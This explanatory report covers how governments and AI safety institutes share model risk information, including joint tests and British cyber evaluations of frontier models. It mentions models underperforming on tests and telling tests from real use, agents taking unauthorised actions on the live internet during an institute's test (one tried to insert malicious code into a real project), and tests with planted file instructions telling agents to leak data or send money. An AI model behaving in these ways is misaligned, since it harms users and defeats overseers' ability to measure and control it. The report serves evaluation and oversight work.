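# International sharing of information for AI risk assessment, and what is lost without it

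## What governments need to know about an AI model, and who holds it

International sharing of information for AI risk assessment is the exchange of knowledge about the dangers of advanced AI models, both among governments and between governments and companies. These are general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on vast amounts of data instead of programming them line by line, and the finished models can write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these skills can be used to cause harm, since a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them.

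Governments want to know how far such abilities extend, but developers hold most of the evidence, and the leading developers are a few companies in the United States and China. Here, "model information" refers to this evidence, which covers anything about a model that bears on its risks, from test results to accident reports.

Governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, to get some of this information first-hand. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists eleven of them, and Germany decided in June 2026 to found its own. The two institutes most relevant to what follows are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Several institutes also compare methods through an international network.

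### From a threat to a judgment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes risk management as usually having four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A risk assessment covers roughly the first two.

A risk assessment starts with a specific threat scenario. For example, a person with little training might tell a model to break into a company's network and steal its research. This would cause harm only if the model is capable of breaking in, its safeguards (the refusal training and filters that keep a model from giving dangerous help) fail, and the break-in does damage before anyone stops it. Capability, safeguards and likely harm are separate questions, and a single test seldom covers all three.

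One example is AISI's test of three models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The institute built a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must plan an attack, chain the steps together and recover from failures without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in the title solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as twelve successes out of twelve for GPT-6.2 Astra and eleven out of eleven for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault. The median cost of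 a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to about $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

So the judgment on capability is firm. The test provides no evidence about safeguards, because AISI ran the models with their cyber protections off. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky security work, but the test does not show how well they work. The evidence on likely harm is partial. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so these runs do not show whether a model would escape notice in a real company.

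Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded anyway, with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That seems reasonable. Bengio and colleagues call this bind an "evidence dilemma", because a government may act wrongly if it acts early and may leave people exposed if it waits for proof.

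GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the other models' successes. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing effort or different prompts. Testers use prompts, tools, time and extra training to try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to elicit the ability. Bengio and colleagues also document experiments in which models performed below their ability during tests, and report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence of low risk, especially when the testers had little access or money. Even a success shows only the minimum a model can do, and AISI described its own result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason.

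Elicitation takes time, and outside testers rarely get much. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The paper finds that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that broke. Short testing periods mainly increase false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. They also produce false positives, where testers overrate a danger because they lacked the time or context to check it.

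### Five kinds of model information

Governments first need to know the methods and test items, including what the testers asked the model to do, under which conditions, and how they scored it. A foreign government that hears only the "twelve out of twelve" result from Zero Energy cannot interpret it. If it also knows that the test network had no defenders and no planted route, it can work out which of its own networks the result applies to. With the full design, it could repeat the test on another model.

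Governments also need a model's test results, and a headline result is much less useful than the full record. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns the country's organisations about Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model with strong hacking ability. The agency writes "Anthropic says" when it describes the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks. That is honest, and about as far as a government can go on a company's word. With records of the underlying test runs, the agency could judge how often the attacks worked and against what. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may report only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a way round them. In a halfway arrangement, OpenAI once gave METR, an American non-profit evaluator, a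 formal assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This is better than no assurance, but it still required METR to trust OpenAI.

A government with access to a model can run its own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites pre-release testing by the British and American institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. A government without such access has to wait for the commercial product. By then customers are already exposed to any safety problems, and usage limits on ordinary accounts may prevent testers from running enough trials to be confident in their results.

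Testing alone is least able to replace information about a model's training and internal use. Suppose a model does badly on questions about dangerous pathogens. It may never have learned the material because the developer filtered it out of the training data, a method that Bengio and colleagues report can work. Or it may have learned the material but refuse to provide it. The two cases can look alike from outside, but a criminal would find it hard to restore the missing knowledge and might get past a refusal with a clever prompt. A government that knows what the developer filtered, and how much remained in the data, can tell which case it is probably facing and where to probe. Leading companies also have systems more capable than anything they sell, and Brundage and colleagues note that a developer might keep a dangerous system for internal use only. Testing the developer's public products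 would not reveal that system.

The last kind is the incident report, an account of something that went wrong. In July 2026 AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own tests. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. AISI disclosed this in August and stopped its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it changed before resuming most of them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. Another institute can compare its own set-up with that list. A government that gets no report has to reconstruct events from outside. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an external regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only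 the model's inputs and outputs. To examine anything deeper, the regulator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

Some information about AI models is an information hazard, meaning true information that could cause harm if it reached the wrong people. A full transcript of a biological test may name specific pathogens, and a report on a weak filter also shows readers how to get past it. Companies already withhold details of their chemical, biological and nuclear threat models for this reason. There are serious arguments both for and against governments sharing such findings with one another.

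### How deep the access goes

"The government tested the model" can mean very different things.

The shallowest way to test a model is through an account that any customer can open. This shows how the finished product, including its safeguards, responds to a user, so it is a reasonable way to start judging the safeguards. It is a poor test of capability, because when the model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether the model could have done it.

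Testers can get past that if the developer supplies a version without refusal training or disables the filters that screen questions and answers. AISI had this kind of access for Zero Energy. An institute that wants to judge the risk of a model in public use needs to test it both with and without safeguards. Testing only without them shows how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed, but not how likely they are to fail.

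Even when a model has no safeguards, a tester who can only ask questions and read the answers sees just a sample of what it can produce. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), while a criminal with a script can try a hundred thousand times. Some developers could narrow this gap by showing testers the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Charnock and colleagues class this as "grey-box" access, between the "black box" of questions and answers and the "white box" of full access to the model's inner workings.

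The deepest form of access is having the weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model. Whoever has them can train the model further, strip out its refusals, watch its internal activity while it works, and keep testing for as long as they like. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered abilities that question-and-answer tests had missed. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company, have a reason to refuse to share the weights, because a leaked copy can't be recovered. But white-box testing, which examines the model's internals, doesn't strictly require handing the weights over. Testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can visit the developer and test there.

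Anyone can download an open-weight model, so every government has the deepest access to it from the day of release. But a government won't learn from the weights what the developer trained the model on, what the developer's tests found, or what stronger model the developer is running in-house.

### Risks that arrive from abroad

This is an international matter because countries use models built elsewhere. Of the notable models of 2024, 64.5 per cent came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China, according to a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. The same few models run inside hospitals, banks and software firms in countries that had no part in building them, so one flaw can surface in many places at once.

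A country can also be harmed by a model it hasn't bought. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the falling cost of these attacks to freely available hacking software, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Both the open models and the resold access can cross borders. The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that offered a typical criminal nothing new, so the rise is evidence of greater speed and volume more than of new abilities. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, predicts that stronger abilities will spread too. It treats Claude Mythos as the first of a class, and cites a specialised OpenAI model and the progress that the Chinese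 security firm 360 has reported on its own system.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) cites both a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and similar concerns from China's top intelligence official.

A government that hosts no leading developer can open an ordinary account, but it needs permission from a company or another government for any deeper access. This is true even of Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) is perhaps the most experienced in the world. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. Goodwill may not be enough if the developer's home government objects. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security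 Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted an American review before AISI tested new American models. By October the White House had reportedly dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in December. He gave the usual reason, that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it adopted such a rule alone. The worry is plausible for a mid-sized market, though a company that withdraws also loses customers, and nobody has tested how far companies would go. But when testing is voluntary, Wählisch observes, an institute that criticises a company too sharply may lose its access, while the company can cite the government's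 tests in its publications without disclosing what they found.

### What two testers gain by pooling, and what it costs

Suppose two institutes do get access to the same model. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much it could help them to share their findings.

The model has a dangerous capability, and each institute on its own misses it with probability q = 0.4. If they pool their results, the danger stays hidden only when both miss. That chance depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two institutes always miss together. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each institute's score then has mean q and variance q(1−q). The chance of a double miss is the mean of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of the means plus the covariance:

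P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1−q) = 0.16 + 0.24ρ

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Both institutes miss | At least one catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If two institutes each have a 40 per cent chance of overlooking a danger, and their misses are independent, pooling their findings cuts the risk of overlooking it to 16 per cent. Pooling doesn't reduce the risk at all if their misses are perfectly correlated, because the second institute then misses whatever the first does.

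Adding a second institute can also increase false alarms. Suppose each institute wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, independently of the other. If governments act on any alarm, a harmless model is cleared only when neither institute flags it, so the false-alarm rate becomes 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent, nearly double. Among a hundred models, ten of them dangerous, one institute working alone would on average catch six and wrongly flag between four and five. Two institutes with independent misses would catch between eight and nine and wrongly flag about nine. In the worst combination, where the misses coincide but the false alarms don't, the pair would still catch only six and wrongly flag about nine.

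Governments could require both institutes to agree before anyone acts. This would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25 per cent, but if the institutes' misses are independent, it would raise the chance of letting the dangerous model through to 64 per cent. It would be better to treat an alarm as a reason to look again. For that, the second institute needs the first one's method and transcripts, not just a yes or no.

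Sharing helps most when the tests differ. Two institutes that run the same questions through the same kind of account are likely to be near the bottom of the table. They move toward the top if one tests with the safeguards off and the other has inside knowledge of the training data, or if they try different languages and attacks. But governments also want results they can compare. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint test in 2024, even small differences in method affected the results, according to *FACT SHEET*, from the US standards agency NIST. Institutes therefore need some identical tests for comparing models and some different ones for finding dangers, and they need to know which kind the other has run.

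### Four possible losses

When model information stays where it is, or travels too slowly, a government can lose in four ways.

- Undetected risks: a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard goes unnoticed because the people who would have found it had too little access, or never saw the clue that another tester held.
- Unchecked results: a company or a government announces a finding, reassuring or alarming, and no outsider is in a position to confirm it. AISI's work on Zero Energy is the opposite case, since it supported OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's scale.
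- Late warnings: the information does arrive, but after the release, the attack or the decision for which someone needed it.
- Results that cannot be compared: two bodies have each tested something, and their numbers don't fit together because the methods differed or remained secret. Brundage and colleagues make the related point about companies' safety practices, which are so hard to compare without shared assessment that a weakness across the whole industry may show itself only when something fails.

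## The network of national institutes and its joint tests

Nine countries and the European Union compare how they test AI models through a standing forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have run three joint tests and written a guide to testing methods. A government without access to a closed model would also want the members' findings about that model, but no published document shows members sharing such findings through the Network.

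### The launch in San Francisco

TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the Seoul Statement defined no specific goals or mechanisms for the Network. It listed only steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and exchanging evaluations. The members first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, at the invitation of the US Departments of Commerce and State, and the American institute took the chair.

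The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the list was the same in July 2026. China, one of the two countries where the leading developers work, is not a member. In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

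In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members planned to develop common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". They also planned to share research results only "as appropriate". An institute that tests a model before release under an agreement with the developer can therefore withhold its findings without breaking any promise to the other members.

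The members also issued a *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which names six qualities of a good assessment. It should be actionable, pointing to specific countermeasures, for instance because the assessors set a tolerable level of risk in advance. It should be transparent about methods and results, comprehensive enough to connect a model's abilities with real-world harm, and open to experts from outside government. Assessors should repeat it throughout a model's life, including after release, and document it well enough for an independent evaluator to reproduce it.

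All of this is advice, and members "retain flexibility" to conduct and adapt their assessments. Anyone disclosing sensitive information should account for "safety, privacy, and commercial considerations", so a company's wish for secrecy is an acceptable reason to hold something back. This advice appears under the same heading as the call for transparency.

### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024 so that they could present it at the Network's launch. The Network's short report on the test, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024), is unusually frank about what went wrong.

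The three institutes wanted to learn what happens when three governments try to run the same test. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages. These benchmarks have little to do with danger, and the institutes knew that models probably already scored close to the maximum on GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0.

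The three institutes got different results. Each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering a maths problem. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American run and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean one.

The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much the model could write and the way the scoring program extracted the final answer. If the right answer is 42, a model that reasons correctly still gets no mark if it hits the length limit just before stating the answer, or if it writes "$42.00" and the program accepts only "42". After the institutes aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

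| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | no examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | no examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

In Singapore's count, the share of wrong answers fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes came from the test.

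This fault matters little on a maths benchmark, but in a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack, it would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Institutes that exchanged only their scores would see that their results differed but could not tell why. These three found out because they exchanged code and transcripts, which is easy with a public model and public questions. An institute that has tested a closed model on secret questions under a confidentiality agreement may not be able to share its transcripts.

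The spread in F1 scores was wider on SQuAD 2.0. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave). The scores differed because of elicitation, not because anyone had made a mistake. The Americans had spent extra time letting the model reason and tuning detailed instructions until it did well. Their figure is probably nearer to what the model can do for somebody who makes an effort, which is needed to assess deliberate misuse. The British figure is probably nearer to what a casual user would get, which may be needed to assess everyday reliability. The institutes found it helpful to report a range of results across prompting strategies.

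Only the American institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave its worked reasoning examples in English for every language, so the test may again have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Native speakers were the main asset of the second test, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led and the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The test examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the main part in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, a set of 699 prompts in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin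 Chinese and Telugu, although they used only part of the set in some languages. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. A third model graded every reply, and people fluent in the language then graded the replies again.

For both models, safeguards in the other languages came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest on intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. The Network's summary for Paris, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), adds that human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader in several languages, especially those with less training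 data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

This is the kind of work the Network does best. Few institutes could find fluent graders for all ten languages on their own staff.

Britain ran a second part, on cybersecurity. Mistral Large made 800 attempts at Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, with instructions in English and Korean. It also answered 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. The summary contains no success rates for either test.

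The results on safeguards are incomplete for a different reason: Vij and colleagues name the two models but report their scores under the labels A and B, without revealing which is which. Anyone can download both models, so this secrecy protects little, and a ministry choosing between them could not tell which scores belong to which. The Network was testing the evaluation methods, and it warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

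### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

In the third test, the members moved on to AI agents. They published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), is the full report.

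Singapore led the part on data leakage and fraud. Two anonymous models, one closed and one open-weight, worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user wanted something harmless, but a file the model had to read contained a planted instruction to leak private data or send money to a stranger. Other requests were careless, such as one to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

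On average, the closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the open one about 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99 per cent.

A "fail" covered more than dangerous behaviour, so the open model acted dangerously less often than its failure rate of about three in four suggests. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on the careless requests, if it couldn't work its tools. Execution failures were common, at around 30 per cent on harmless tasks in English, and they explain some of the low score. The graders also disagreed about what counts as harm, for instance whether an agent may send somebody's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.078),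 so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

The testers also examined whether models can replace human graders. One judge model disagreed with the human graders on about 23 per cent of the tasks and the other on about 28 per cent, mostly because the models were too lenient. In one task, the agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judge models treated the request as harmless.

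Britain led the cybersecurity part. With Australia and the European Union's AI Office, it tested two anonymous open models on Cybench and on 79 easier exercises from Intercode. The testers then changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, brought almost no extra successes, although stronger models might have used it better. Faults in the test environment were more worrying. The models ran into them on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

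Two accounts of the same test contradict each other on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Seah and colleagues found that Model E's success rate declined at higher temperatures while Model F's hardly changed. AISI's shorter account, *International joint testing exercise* (2025), reports the reverse. Presumably somebody swapped the labels, but outsiders can't rerun the test to check because the models are anonymous.

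The American role also changed over the three exercises.

| Test | Models tested | Participants | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | joint leader, ran tests |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B (both open) | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | contributed to the cybersecurity analysis only |
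| July 2025 | four anonymous models in the main tests, one closed and three open | the same nine | not listed |

For the second test, the Network's summary credits the United States with "input and analysis" on cybersecurity, but neither Vij and colleagues nor the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists it as a participant. For the third, the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written, but no American institute is listed among the participants. The published accounts don't explain this. The US government was turning its AI Safety Institute into CAISI at about that time, which may be the reason.

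### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met again, in San Diego, and the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator.

CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, which showed that the United States was taking part again. CAISI says in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it participates to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". In 2024 the American institute had signed a mission statement about sharing the benefits of AI "amongst countries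 at all stages of development". A common way of recording test settings is just as useful if it serves American interests. But these aims could affect which findings CAISI shares, since it will presumably consider whether sharing each one serves the United States.

In February 2026 the members published the points they had agreed on so far. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight, most of which a careful experimenter in any field would accept. Evaluators should know why they are running a test, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, check for errors, state the uncertainty, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. They should also consider different languages and cultures, which was the lesson of the second joint test.

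Members left five questions open. They had not settled what evaluators should prioritise when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole AI systems as opposed to bare models, or what information evaluators should share. On sharing, they noted that openness about methods can conflict with the aim of keeping others from reproducing dangerous capabilities. The fifth question was whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the measured ability could lead to harm. There is a fair reason for leaving this open, since a score on a public benchmark need not measure any risk. Still, the same governments had agreed in 2024 that an estimate of risk should map to the harm that could result.

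### What the Seoul guide asks evaluators to record

The Network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests of what models can do. It asks them to keep:

- the exact version of the model, the provider that served it, and any known details of how
- the version of the test code, the prompts, the scoring rules, and settings such as temperature and reasoning effort
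- whether the safeguards were on or off, the reason for that choice, and any attempts to get past them
- each change during elicitation and its effect, including settings that the evaluators tried and dropped
- full logs of what went into and came out of the model, plus the logs of any model that acted as judge

With such records, the three institutes of 2024 could have found the cause of their GSM8K gap by comparing two files. On the SQuAD problem, the guide says that scoring should always be the same across models, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and report results only from the rest. Otherwise the prompts may fit those particular questions and overstate the model's ability. The judge models performed poorly in 2025, and the guide also tells evaluators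 to check automated grades against human ones.

The guide leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out agents, although the members note that many of its practices apply to them. Zero Energy, the simulated company network that AISI used to test OpenAI's models, would mostly fall outside the guide. The members say they chose automated tests because a new evaluator is likely to run those first, and that they may cover other areas later. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next priority.

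The guide also has no rule about which other governments should see the records it tells evaluators to keep.

### What passes through the Network

On the public record, members freely exchange methods, including code and transcripts. They also exchange results on open-weight models and then publish them, often under anonymous labels. Smaller groups of members do the same. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, for example, describes a joint test with South Korea of whether agents leak data in customer service and office work. Of the three joint exercises, only the third included closed models, and it did not name them. Its tasks came almost entirely from public benchmarks, and Seah and colleagues mention no special access to the models.

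Institutes have published findings from confidential tests of a named closed model separately from the network's joint tests. In the week of the network's launch, the American and British institutes published preliminary results from their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and TIME quoted their finding that its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". The two governments had their own access to the model, and there is no sign that the network's other eight members heard of the results before the public did.

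A confidential exchange would leave no public trace, so the missing evidence doesn't show that none takes place. But what the members have written about sharing suggests that they don't yet have a channel for it. In February 2026 they called the matter open. Five months later Canada's institute took it up in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), a post on the website of the Canadian industry ministry. The institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need everything to fix a flaw. It writes that results documenting jailbreak methods "could be securely transmitted" to parties such as the members of the Network. *Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, likewise treats protocols for data-sharing and emergency communication as something the institutes still need to establish.

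Members probably use the Network to share methods and test open models, but not to regularly share confidential findings on closed ones. Individual members may well exchange information privately.

One probable reason is that few members have much to share. The American and British institutes have tested leading models before release, while most of the others depend on models that anyone can buy or download. If members pooled their confidential findings, those two institutes would therefore supply most of them. Each disclosure would also risk the goodwill of developers, which at least the British institute relies on for access.

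### Retreat or groundwork

The narrower remit can look like a retreat from safety. The Network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and its main output since then has been guidance. In its account of the Seoul meeting, AISI promises more guidance and doesn't mention a fourth test. The 2024 plans included common approaches to interpreting test results, but the 2026 guide excludes them. It also excludes tests of safeguards, although the second joint exercise was largely about them. Following every recommendation in the guide would not necessarily tell an institute whether a model is safe to release.

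The other reading is that the members are laying the groundwork needed to make shared results meaningful. The first joint test is the best argument for this reading. If three capable institutes can differ by more than six points on school arithmetic because of a length limit and a scoring script, their governments should not compare scores on questions about pathogens without knowing how each test was run. The technical remit may also have helped to keep the United States involved. It was missing from the third test but hosted the meeting that confirmed the new name. Without the United States, whose government is closest to most of the leading developers, the network would have even less information to share.

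The groundwork argument is right about the order of the steps, but it does not explain why the members have made so little progress on sharing itself. Twenty months after their first test, they had agreed on how to keep a log of an evaluation but not on who else may read it. Sharing needs agreements on secrecy and trust more than it needs better statistics, and the members could have negotiated those agreements alongside the technical work.

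## British testing of American models, and Washington's limits on it in 2026

Britain and the United States had their own arrangement for sharing information about models before the Network first met. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models together and share access. Britain has since probably tested more unreleased American models than any other foreign government. But companies gave it access voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House interrupted that access by asking two of them to wait.

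### From joint tests to direct access

AISI was already testing models before their release by February 2024, when it was about three months old. On 2 April it announced the agreement with its American counterpart, which covered joint tests, research insights, staff exchanges and, most valuably, access to models. AISI's May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute promises cooperation on best practices and research findings, which is useful but doesn't provide access to unreleased models.

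The first joint test, from November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the model's safeguards easy to get around. The second, published on 18 December, covered o1, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking and software development. The models are long obsolete, but the procedure was new. A company gave two governments an unreleased product, and the governments published a joint account of what it could do.

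The two institutes don't seem to have run another joint pre-release test of an American model. AISI's list of publications, which runs to late October 2026, includes none. They did publish a joint test of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

By then AISI mostly dealt with the companies directly. In September 2025 it described "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure. In this kind of work, testers look for ways past a model's safeguards and report them to the company, which fixes them before the next attempt. The institute learns how the safeguards work and how they fail, which it couldn't learn from published scores. AISI also checked an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest large model, for misalignment (a tendency to act against its developers' intentions), and it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind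 in December 2025. So Britain no longer needed Washington's help to get access to American models, as long as Washington didn't object.

### What AISI found in the spring of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that the company considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, with some reason, because a company gains from a reputation for building powerful models and few outsiders could check its claims.

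AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text, the "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which is older and easier than Zero Energy. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

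Ten attempts is a small sample, so a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent (the exact 95 per cent interval). This imprecision matters less to a government than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

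In a real network, though, the early failures might alert somebody. The range had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts, so the failure is poor evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

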